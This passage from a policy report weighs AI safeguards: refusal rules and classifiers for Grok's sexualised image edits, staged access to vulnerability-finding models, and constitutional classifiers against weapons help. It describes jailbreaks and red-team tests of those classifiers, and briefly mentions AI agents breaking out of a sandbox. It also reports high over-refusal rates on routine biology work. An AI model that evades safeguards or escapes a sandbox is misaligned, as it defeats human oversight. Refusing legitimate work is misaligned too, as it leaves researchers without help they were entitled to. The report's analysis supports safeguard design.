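Someone determined to make these images can use one of those sites. Many of Grok's users probably wouldn't have done so, since the number of images rose fourteenfold within days of Musk's post, when users only had to type a sentence in public. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, according to Conger and colleagues. On their conservative estimate, Grok posted that many sexualised images of women about every five hours. A video takes more work than an image, but the gap suggests that convenience made a large difference.

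### What each safeguard costs users

A developer can have its system refuse to edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing or sexual poses. A filter examines the instruction and the picture before the model runs, so a refused request can use less computing power than a completed one. The restriction barely affects people who want other edits, such as a new background or a hat on their dog.

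Blocking these edits also stops people who have a legitimate reason to make them. A clothing shop may want to show a new swimsuit on a model it has hired, an artist may be working from photographs of a life model, and a patient may want to see the likely result of surgery. A photograph doesn't show whether its subject agreed to the edit. The developer could ask for proof of consent, but this would take time and reduce privacy. The shop could use ordinary editing software or an invented person, at some extra cost.

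X's first restriction, which limited the image tools to paying users, protected victims less and took more from ordinary users than the refusal rule announced six days later. Everyone who didn't pay lost the tools, including people with harmless requests, and any abuser who paid could still use them. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, found explicit AI-made images of herself on X. She told Fortune that the paid-only rule placed "an undue burden on the victims", who would have to report abusers to the police. Payment may make abusers easier to identify, but only after they have posted the images.

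Developers can also check each finished picture with a classifier, a model trained to sort images into harmful and harmless. This catches some sexualised images that result from innocent-looking requests. Bouchaud and Conger et al. used AI models to sort Grok's pictures after it had posted them, so xAI could have run a similar check before posting. At a hypothetical price of 0.02 cents per check, checking all 4.4 million images would have cost 880 dollars.

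Such a check will block some harmless images. If Grok made 30,000 harmless images a day and the classifier wrongly blocked 1 per cent, 300 requests would fail each day. This would probably mostly affect sellers of underwear and swimwear, artists who draw nudes, and doctors who need pictures of skin or anatomy.

Developers can measure these errors by reviewing a sample of blocked pictures of adults, but they can't test safeguards against child abuse images in the same way. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position*, a paper on AI and child safety, that generating such images is illegal in the United States even as a test, and that no standard collection of test images exists. Developers either test with harmless stand-ins or skip the test, so they can't directly measure how often their filters miss abuse images. Reviewing real abuse material can also traumatise the reviewers.

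Removing child abuse material from training data has practically no downside for users, since nobody has a legitimate use for a model's ability to reproduce it. Developers can exclude websites known to host such material and scan the rest. This doesn't guarantee safety, though, because an image model can combine things it has learned separately. Kale and colleagues trained models on pictures of blonde people and pictures of people in glasses, but none of blonde people in glasses, and the models could still draw them.

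A developer could go further and remove all adult sexual material from the training data, so that the model has less to combine. That would make the model less useful to artists and makers of lawful adult content, and it might make medical images worse. It would also do little to prevent pictures of adults in swimwear, because a model that can draw people and clothes can combine them.

Developers can find known abuse images by matching hashes, short codes computed from a picture's contents. Organisations that receive reports of abuse material, such as the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, share these codes so that companies don't have to hold the pictures. A developer can compare the codes with its training data and with pictures that users upload. False matches should be rare, so artists and shops lose very little, although all users have their uploads scanned. The method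 can't recognise a generated picture that nobody has reported yet.

These safeguards work best when the developer runs the model on its own computers. Kale and colleagues point out that people who download an open-weight model can remove its filters or train it further on abuse material. Cleaning the original training data still helps, but further training can undo part of the benefit.

### What the law requires

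The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-made ones. It also requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up a removal process, so this duty did not yet apply when Grok's images spread in January. The Act leaves victims to find the images and ask for their removal, and other people may have copied them by then.

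Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without their explicit consent, according to *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026). The ban also covers child sexual abuse material. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) explains that providers need adequate technical safeguards, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection, before they put a system on the market.

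Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Victims can complain to the authorities or go directly to court. On the first day of the ban, the European Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services.

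Both laws centre on nudity and sexual activity. Many of the images in the January estimates showed people in swimwear or underwear, and some of those may fall outside both laws. The ban's exact scope is still unsettled, because the Commission's draft guidelines are open for comment until 8 January 2027. The EU's consent exception should protect the clothing shop and its hired model, but a provider that can't verify consent and faces a large fine for guessing wrong may refuse the shop's request anyway.

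### Why the safeguards came late

xAI had plenty of warning. The news site 404 Media reported in May 2025 that Grok would undress women in public on X, in an article cited by *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind such images. Common Sense Media (2026), which reviews technology for families, also dates the misuse to that summer.

The legal limits on testing explain little of the delay, because they apply to child abuse material and most of the images showed adults. xAI could lawfully have photographed willing employees and checked whether Grok would edit the photos to show them in swimwear.

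Incentives are a more likely explanation. As with curl's maintainers, the people harmed weren't the ones making the requests, and the company had advertised adult content as a feature. The surge may also have helped X, and blocking the images could have reduced its traffic. On 6 January its head of product, Nikita Bier, announced the highest engagement in X's history, though he didn't mention the images.

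xAI could also have switched off image editing while it built better filters. As Lawfare notes, it started charging instead. That change came on 8 January, one day before Ofcom's deadline for a reply, and the broader restrictions followed two days after Ofcom opened its investigation. The timing doesn't prove that regulators caused either change, because public anger was growing too. But Ofcom had no legal power to investigate the making of images on the standalone Grok service, and xAI restricted it anyway after Ofcom got in touch. The company could evidently have afforded the measure before anyone asked.

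## Giving software defenders early access to models that find security flaws

A developer can have its chatbot refuse all requests to undress a stranger, because hardly anyone has a good reason to ask. Requests to find security flaws in software are harder to refuse outright, because people have to find a flaw before they can either repair or exploit it. OpenAI's agents also relied on finding security flaws when they broke out of their sandbox and into Hugging Face.

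A developer can give a model that finds security flaws to organisations that write or maintain widely used software before releasing it more widely. These organisations search their code, fix the flaws they find and send out updates. Attackers then have fewer flaws left to find by the time the model or a rival's equivalent reaches everyone else. This protects anyone who relies on the software, including people who have never used an AI model.

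### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. Anthropic (2026) reported that its new general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave the model to about 50 organisations instead of selling it to the public. The founding partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation.

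On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that a general release had to wait for safeguards against misuse that, to Anthropic's knowledge, no developer had yet built.

But by 12 June, customers were using Fable 5, a related model with guardrails. The original partners therefore had a head start of at most 66 days over those customers, and a longer one over anyone seeking the same abilities without guardrails.

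In the first month, the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 400 of these. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published how many flaws the partners have fixed in their own software, so the project's work on open-source code is its best-documented part.

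### From suspected flaw to installed repair

Anthropic scans open-source projects itself and reports flaws to the maintainers. It keeps a public dashboard of the results. Coopersmith (2026) recorded some of the May figures in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected by the AI | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed by reviewers | 1,587 (serious flaws only) | 6,009 |
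| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Repair installed by most users | unknown | unknown |

By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the suspected flaws and confirmed 94 per cent of them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this rate includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainers don't intend to fix. The share of findings that maintainers needed to hear about is therefore lower than the share that were real.

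Outside firms checked 1,862 of the reported flaws before maintainers received them. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly, without this check, and warns that they may include false alarms (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic and its reviewers have not yet reported many confirmed flaws because they lack the capacity.

Maintainers had patched about 12 per cent of the reported flaws by November, up from 6 per cent in May. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only flaws already patched, in which case the true average is longer.

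Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on security flaws, counts far fewer repairs. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) finds 217 in Anthropic's public ledger, a list of individual findings. The ledger and the dashboard show almost the same number of reports sent, so they probably differ in how they record repairs. Anthropic withholds a flaw's details until its disclosure period ends, and it may not mark some flaws as fixed in the ledger until then. The trend also depends on the source. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found 202 repairs in the ledger in early September, when the dashboard showed 421. Over the next two months, the ledger gained 15 repairs and the dashboard gained 208.

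A repair protects people only once it is installed, and neither source reports how many have been. For example, one of the flaws was in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices. It would have let an attacker set up a fake bank website that looked legitimate. The library's developers have fixed the flaw, but a device remains exposed until it receives the new version.

### OpenAI's tiers

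OpenAI restricts some uses of a model instead of withholding the whole model. GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September 2026, is its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety framework. The public version reviews code for security problems and writes patches. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, it refuses more advanced requests, such as writing an exploit (a program that proves a flaw is real by attacking it).

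Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that a small group of testers gets Astra's advanced cyber features first. OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders through Daybreak, its programme for vetted security workers. OpenAI decides who may join by considering who applicants are, what they want to do and whether this would strengthen security more widely.

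The tiers can differ widely in how many requests they answer. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes a test of advanced security requests on an earlier generation of models. The public model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered 1.5 per cent of the requests. The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, offers the same model without the filters around it, which answered 2 per cent. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available in the higher tier, Daybreak Red, answered 95 per cent. Removing the filters made little difference because the model itself still refused many of these requests. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber separately to refuse fewer.

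Daybreak Blue is more useful for other defensive work, such as investigating a break-in. Hugging Face's staff needed this kind of help in July, when commercial models refused to analyse their attack log. A company in that position would benefit only if it already had approval when the attack began.

### What users give up

Under Glasswing, most users had to wait for a better model. If we again assume that a better model is worth 5 dollars a month to a user, a 66-day wait costs that user 11 dollars, compared with 15 cents a year for isolating dangerous tests in the earlier example. The cost is lower if Anthropic would have needed some of those days to prepare the release anyway. Nobody lost a model they were already using, but 11 dollars each is hard to call negligible across millions of users.

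Astra's restrictions affect most users much less, since few people ever ask for an exploit. They hurt students, independent researchers and small security firms without approval, and may also hurt the maintainers these people are trying to help. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, says that a report with a working exploit is "basically job done" because an engineer can verify it right away. A volunteer who finds a flaw with the public version of Astra has to write the exploit without its help or send a report that takes longer to check.

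Withdrawing a model after release is much more disruptive. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a related model with stronger cyber abilities. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls. Sobhan (2026) notes in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

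The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to tell foreign nationals from other users, according to Free Press Journal. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the company therefore shut off both models for every customer. Its older models kept running. The government feared that people could get around the guardrails but didn't give detailed evidence, according to exchange4media's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 globally after US security order* (2026).

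Defenders also lost access, and the government only let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers two weeks later (Fortune, 2026). Fable 5 came back on 1 July, 19 days after the order (Bove, 2026). At 5 dollars a month, those 19 days cost each user about 3 dollars. That is less than the 11 dollars for the Glasswing wait, but it leaves out the work of switching models without warning, which could easily cost a business far more. A developer that stages a release from the start avoids this kind of disruption.

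### How long the head start lasts

Defenders' head start ends when attackers can get a comparable model without safeguards, most likely an open-weight one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, estimated how long this takes in its July 2026 paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI gave open-weight and closed models the same cyber tasks, then compared each open-weight model's release date with that of the earlier closed model whose performance it matched.

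GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks, where they had to carry out a long attack from start to finish. On these, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it used fewer networks than short tasks. The estimated lag, which applies only to cyber tasks, is therefore four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

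In an invented example, a defender finds a flaw on day 0, the day defenders get access to the closed model. The maintainer releases a repair on day 45, and most machines have it by day 120. Open-weight models catch up four to seven months after day 0, between day 120 and day 210. The margin is the number of days from when most machines have the repair to when attackers get a comparable model. The other rows in the table change the repair date but keep the 75 days that users take to install the update.

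| Case | Repair released | Most machines updated | Margin with a 4-month lag | Margin with a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | day 45 | day 120 | 0 days | 90 days |
| Repair takes two weeks | day 14 | day 89 | 31 days | 121 days |
| Repair takes 90 days | day 90 | day 165 | −45 days | 45 days |
| Flaw waits 120 days before anyone reports it | day 165 | day 240 | −120 days | −30 days |

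A negative margin means attackers have the capability while many machines are still vulnerable. The last row matters most for Glasswing, because tens of thousands of suspected flaws have not reached a maintainer. Unreported flaws may never be fixed, in which case the head start only delays the danger.

Faster rivals shrink the benefit in the same way. Suppose "most machines" means 80 per cent and updates spread at a steady pace from day 45 to day 120. If a comparable open-weight model arrives on day 90, only 48 per cent of machines are safe by then, and if the repair is also delayed until day 90, none are. Even a short head start helps, though, because releasing the model to everyone on day 0 would give attackers the full 120 days.

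The dates are illustrative, but delays of this length are realistic. Moody's found that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, according to an October headline in Infosecurity Magazine.

Releasing a patch can also endanger people who are slow to install it. Jim Reavis, who heads the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, says in TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws* that a patch gives attackers "a complete blueprint" for an exploit. In the basic case, the danger could therefore start when the patch is released on day 45, before any open-weight model catches up. Under the software industry's usual rules, the finder publishes the details of the flaw about 45 days after the patch. That would be day 90, a month before most machines are safe.

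If open-weight models had kept to their usual lag of four to seven months, attackers could have had a comparable model between early August and early November 2026, counting from the launch of Glasswing. Maintainers had repaired only about one in eight of the reported open-source flaws by then, so most would still have been unrepaired. But AISI cautions that its estimate of the lag doesn't predict when open-weight models will match Mythos Preview, which was an unusually large jump. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

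### Which defenders get access

Early access may favor firms that are already powerful. Apple, Google and Microsoft could secure their products with Mythos Preview, which smaller competitors couldn't use. One partner bank also used the model to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, a benefit that banks outside the project didn't have.

When a partner fixes code that other companies also use, those companies get the fix too, even if they are the partner's competitors. Anthropic has also loosened its confidentiality rules so that partners can share findings and methods with outsiders, according to Tech Brew. Both measures work well for shared software, but they do less for a small firm with private code that only it can search. Anthropic had about 200 partners in June, and it accepts that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need such tools.

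In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier calls the project "a fantastic PR move" and denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. If he is right, early access gave the partners little advantage and the public little protection, because attackers could already find the same flaws with other tools. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. This is some evidence against Schneier's claim, but the tests measured carrying out attacks rather than finding flaws.

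### The burden on maintainers

Glasswing protects third parties partly by giving more work to software maintainers, who are third parties themselves. By May, maintainers were so busy that some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. If checking each report takes two hours, the 5,087 reports sent by November required about 10,000 hours of checking, or more than five years of full-time work for one person, not including repairs.

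Some of that work achieves little. Curl, which stopped paying for reports in January because so many were worthless, received 45 from Anthropic. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, had examined 34 of them by early November. He decided that 19 weren't security flaws, confirmed six as low in severity, and was undecided about the other nine. Claude may also exaggerate the danger. Garrity compared findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, and found that Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way.

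Anthropic launched a free scanning service called OSS Scanner in October. Maintainers choose whether to join, and they can describe the kinds of attack that matter to their project and pause the reports. Some reports include a proposed fix. Nobody at Anthropic checks the findings first, so maintainers have to check them all themselves. The company says the service is for teams that can already keep up with verified reports.

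Help Net Security reports that in a trial of an early version, professional testers checked 97 findings rated high or critical and judged only one invalid. This result may differ from curl's experience because the trial covered 48 projects and only the most serious findings, while curl is a single, heavily examined project. The testers also wouldn't have to fix the flaws themselves. Letting maintainers opt in seems fair, though it protects users of well-staffed projects more than users of projects run by a single volunteer.

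### Repaired flaws and prevented attacks

Attackers never use most flaws, so the number of repairs overstates the number of attacks prevented. VulnCheck tracked 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two. Garrity takes this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The low number could also mean that defenders repaired the flaws in time, which was the purpose of the project. The figure doesn't show which explanation is right, because nobody knows how many of the flaws attackers would have found on their own.

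If attackers would have used the same share of the 629 repaired flaws, about 0.45 per cent, the repairs kept them from using about three. The share might be much higher once attackers have models as good as Mythos Preview. The value of the repairs also depends heavily on which flaws attackers would have used. A minor bug in a rarely used program might affect almost nobody, while the wolfSSL flaw could have exposed a very large number of people to fake banking sites.

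## Screening conversations for help with biological and chemical weapons

AI developers try to keep their models from helping anyone make biological or chemical weapons, because people exposed to a pathogen or nerve agent have no remedy as quick as a software patch. One way to do this is to screen conversations with a classifier and block the dangerous ones.

Screening protects third parties, since a weapon's victims may never have used the model that helped make it. The users it burdens are mostly students, patients, doctors and researchers who ask about poisons and viruses for ordinary reasons. Developers worry about uplift, meaning how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than with other available means. A model that answered every question in detail might bring an untrained person close to an expert's level.

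Developers train their models to refuse questions about making biological and chemical weapons, but people find ways around the training, known as jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak works on most questions in a field. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) argue that universal jailbreaks are the main danger, because a weapon takes many steps to make and a novice can't tell when an answer is wrong. They work at Anthropic, which now uses classifiers like those in the paper to screen conversations with its models.

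### From written rules to a block

The method starts with a "constitution", a plain-English list of what the model may and may not discuss. In the version for chemical weapons, the forbidden categories include acquiring restricted chemicals, and the permitted ones include listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry. The permitted list keeps the classifier from blocking everything that mentions a chemical.

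Next, a language model without refusal training writes questions and answers for each category. Anthropic discards the poor-quality examples and makes variations of the rest by translating them, rephrasing them and adding known kinds of jailbreak. It also adds harmless conversations collected from contractors rather than users. When the rules change, Anthropic can generate new examples and train again without waiting for real attacks.

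Anthropic then trains small language models on these examples. In the first version, one classifier checked the user's request and another checked the answer while the main model was still writing it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and the system stopped the answer if the estimate passed a threshold. Users therefore didn't have to wait for the whole answer to be written and checked before they could start reading. In an automated test on about 10,000 answers to attacks, the system stopped 117 answers only after harmful information had appeared.

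### Two systems in the first version

The best-known results of January 2025 come from two systems, one of which was a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten forbidden questions. About 183 actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours. They submitted 113 reports, but none described a jailbreak that drew answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. However, the prototype also refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, a rate too high for any commercial product.

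The second system, which used smaller classifiers and covered only chemical weapons, was far cheaper. It added 23.7 per cent to the cost of computation and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai. In automated tests it blocked 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 per cent for the same model without classifiers. No human testers attacked this system, so the 4,720 hours of human testing are weak evidence of how well it would have withstood such attacks.

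An increase of 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations is 19 conversations, so chance leaves an uncertainty range of roughly 0.2 to 0.6 points. The breadth of the rules affects the false-refusal rate more than this uncertainty does. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's wider set of weapons, the rate was about 1.74 per cent, more than four times as high.

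Most of the extra computation came from processing users' requests a second time. The average request, including earlier conversation and attached text, was 19,323 tokens long, and the average answer was 607. The classifier that screened requests therefore processed about 97 per cent of the tokens.

### How the second version became cheap

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the system in three steps. They first replaced the two separate classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which reads each answer together with the request that produced it, because an answer can look harmless on its own. This used 50 per cent more compute than their version of the old system, but testers found serious weaknesses less than half as often per query.

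In the second step they added a smaller classifier in front. It checked all traffic and passed about 10 per cent of exchanges to the larger one. Because the small classifier could only pass an exchange on, never refuse it, a false alarm cost some computation and no user lost an answer. The average cost of checking an exchange is

$$k = c_1 + e\,c_2$$

where $c_1$ is the cost of the first check, $c_2$ is the cost of the second and $e$ is the share of exchanges that need it. The small classifier cost about a third as much as the large one. If $c_2$ is 1, then $k$ is 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43, and more than three-quarters of that is the first check.

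The third step made the first check almost free. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes them anyway in order to write. An activation probe is a simple formula that reads a sign of harm from these numbers:

$$p_t = \sigma(w^\top \psi_t + b)$$

Here $\psi_t$ stands for the activations at token $t$, $w$ and $b$ are weights learned from examples, and $\sigma$ converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues use Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model, as an illustration. A probe on this model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, or about 21,000 times as many.

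Such a probe is difficult to train because a harmful exchange often begins harmlessly, but the training label covers the whole exchange. A naive method would penalise the probe for scoring the harmless beginning as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word couldn't trigger an alarm. Each change made the probe more accurate, and using both worked best.

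In the finished system, the probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5 per cent of them to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. With $c_1$ close to zero, $k$ falls from 0.43 to about 0.055, which matches the roughly eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report for this step. The system scores the exchanges passed on by combining the probe's score, weighted 0.55, with the classifier's, weighted 0.45. The combined score works better than either score alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

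### Comparing like with like

The refusal rates that Cunningham and colleagues compare, 0.38 per cent in 2025 and 0.05 per cent for the finished system, were measured differently, so the apparent fall of almost nine-tenths is not a like-for-like comparison. The older figure is the increase in refusals on a sample of conversations, under rules about chemical weapons only. The newer one is the share of all queries that the system flagged when it ran on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, under rules that also cover biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. The same paper contains a fairer comparison with a "last generation" system, which is Anthropic's own rebuilding of the 2025 design under the wider rules.

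| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million test queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

On these figures, refusals fell by about a third between the last generation and the finished system, and they were lower still in the two intermediate designs. The claimed reduction in computing power of more than 40 times is relative to the exchange classifier, which used the most of the four. Compared with the last generation, the reduction was about 29 times. Newer models contributed too, since updating the larger classifier alone cut the computing power it needed to a third.

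The costs in the table are not shares of the main model's running cost. If the last generation added about 24 per cent to that cost, as the 2025 system did, the finished system adds less than 1 per cent.

The evidence for greater security is weaker than the evidence for lower cost. Testers made about 198,000 attempts to break the finished system over about 1,736 hours and found one serious weakness, defined as an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. At the previous generation's rate, they would have found three or four. But if the new system were no better and each attempt were independent, they would still have found one or none about 12 per cent of the time. Anthropic had also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the testers' rewards since the earlier test, which makes the two results harder to compare.

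Nobody in the test found a universal jailbreak for the finished system. Nobody in the paid programme found one for the two classifiers in sequence, but outside experts did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

### What the average user loses

By the cost formula from earlier in the report, the average loss has dropped from about 0.39 to 0.11 cents per request. This assumes that the main model's computation costs one cent per request and that every block is a false refusal that costs the user 2 dollars. The previous generation added 0.24 cents for computation and 0.15 cents for refusals. The current one adds 0.008 cents for computation, from an overhead of about 0.8 per cent, and 0.1 cents for refusals, from a rate of 0.05 per cent. Delay should add little, because the probe runs while the model is writing.

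But the blocks may be concentrated in one group of users, as they were for the pharmacists in the earlier example. A rate of 0.05 per cent means 500 blocks in every million requests. Suppose, for illustration, that all 500 are false and fall on biologists, who send 1 per cent of requests, or 10,000. The system would then block 5 per cent of biologists' requests, at an average cost of 10 cents per request, compared with 0.1 cents across all users.

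The real figure could be lower, because some blocks stop people who are testing the filter or want something dangerous, and some false blocks affect chemists, nurses or novelists. But two findings suggest that scientists get a disproportionate share of false blocks. Sharma and colleagues found that false refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

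A 5 per cent rate would also disrupt more than 5 per cent of the work biologists do with AI agents. They increasingly give agents jobs with many steps, and a refusal at any step can end the whole job. If each step has an independent 5 per cent chance of being blocked, 64 per cent of 20-step jobs will be blocked at least once.

### What biologists ran into in 2026

Tests from 2026 found refusal rates above 5 per cent on tasks that resemble biologists' work. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) adapted 61 routine tasks from published research and gave them to AI agents in 16 combinations of model and surrounding software. One task was to design small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as researchers do when they develop antivenom. Refusal rates on the routine tasks ranged from 7 to 74 per cent, and Anthropic's Opus models refused the most.

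Most refusals came from the providers' filters, before the model could reason about the task. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40 per cent of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4 per cent.

The agents also received 46 invented tasks with a hidden hazard. Nearly every combination refused these less often than the routine tasks. The combinations that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones, which suggests that the filters react to alarming vocabulary rather than to the biology. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the writers of the hazardous tasks avoided obvious warning words while the routine tasks were full of them. The results still mean that biologists lost answers in many cases with no gain in safety.

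*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) keeps the wording of each task almost constant and changes the protein it concerns. Each of its 47 sets has a harmless version, a borderline one and a "dual-use" one, which involves knowledge that could be used for medicine or a weapon. When 19 models were given the same prompts, their refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 per cent.

Models that refused more often were not necessarily better at telling risky prompts from harmless ones. Weidener and colleagues scored how well each model separated the risky versions from the harmless ones, from 0 (no separation) to 1 (perfect separation). Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65 per cent lower than earlier versions of Opus and was no better at catching dual-use prompts.

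Both teams chose tasks likely to trigger a filter, rather than a random sample of biologists' requests, and Wintermute and colleagues caution that their routine tasks are not "perfectly safe". Neither team tested Sonnet 4.5, the model the 0.05 per cent figure refers to. Biologists who study dangerous viruses may be blocked far more often than those who mostly ask for help with statistics.

### Wider filters and fallback models

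The filters on Sonnet 4.5 target a narrow category of weapons-related content, according to Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology at first on the more capable Fable 5, because its tests showed that the model could give a malicious user significant uplift. Anthropic reports that at launch, the safeguards on all subjects together intervened in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average. A session may contain many queries, so that figure can't be compared directly with 0.05 per cent of queries, but it is clearly a heavier burden.

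When a request to Fable 5 is blocked, the system passes it to a less capable model instead of refusing it. That model was Opus 4.8 at launch and Opus 5 by August. Users see a notice that the weaker model is answering, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the release. If the weaker model's answer is worth nine-tenths as much, a user whose request is wrongly blocked loses a tenth of the answer's value instead of all of it.

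Handing a conversation to a weaker model helps only if that model answers. In Wintermute and colleagues' test, the Opus models, including Opus 4.8, refused more routine biology requests than any others. Opus 4.8 may therefore have refused a virologist whom Fable 5 handed over to it, though it would probably have given a good answer to a patient asking about a blood test.

In August Anthropic rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts to comment and retrained the classifier. The company says this cut biology-related handovers by about 85 per cent in its own testing. Most of the original blocks could therefore have been avoided with several weeks' work. Doctors, students and people with questions about their health benefited most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable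 for professional biology research or drug development.

Anthropic could instead have held back the whole model for weeks or months while it improved the classifier. Suppose again that a better model is worth 5 dollars a month to each user. A month's delay for a million users costs 5 million dollars. If 1 per cent of them are biologists who lose the entire benefit for that month, the wide filter costs 50,000 dollars. The filter costs less unless biologists value the model about a hundred times as much as other people do, but they bear the whole loss.

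### Exemptions for researchers

Developers can loosen this screening for researchers whose work they have checked. By May 2025, Anthropic was letting some customers use its models without these classifiers after reviewing whether the organisation was legitimate, followed company policy and kept its information secure. Its Life Sciences Verification Program now offers professionals several models with looser biology safeguards.

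The most capable of them, Mythos 5.2, is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent on a test of scientific research tasks and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. The public version therefore loses little across science as a whole, but for protein design, where the safeguards matter most, the company published a score only for Mythos 5.2.

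OpenAI has a similar scheme for institutions that already have service agreements with it. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, the company concedes that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" and says it considers each applicant's biosafety and security controls, among other things.

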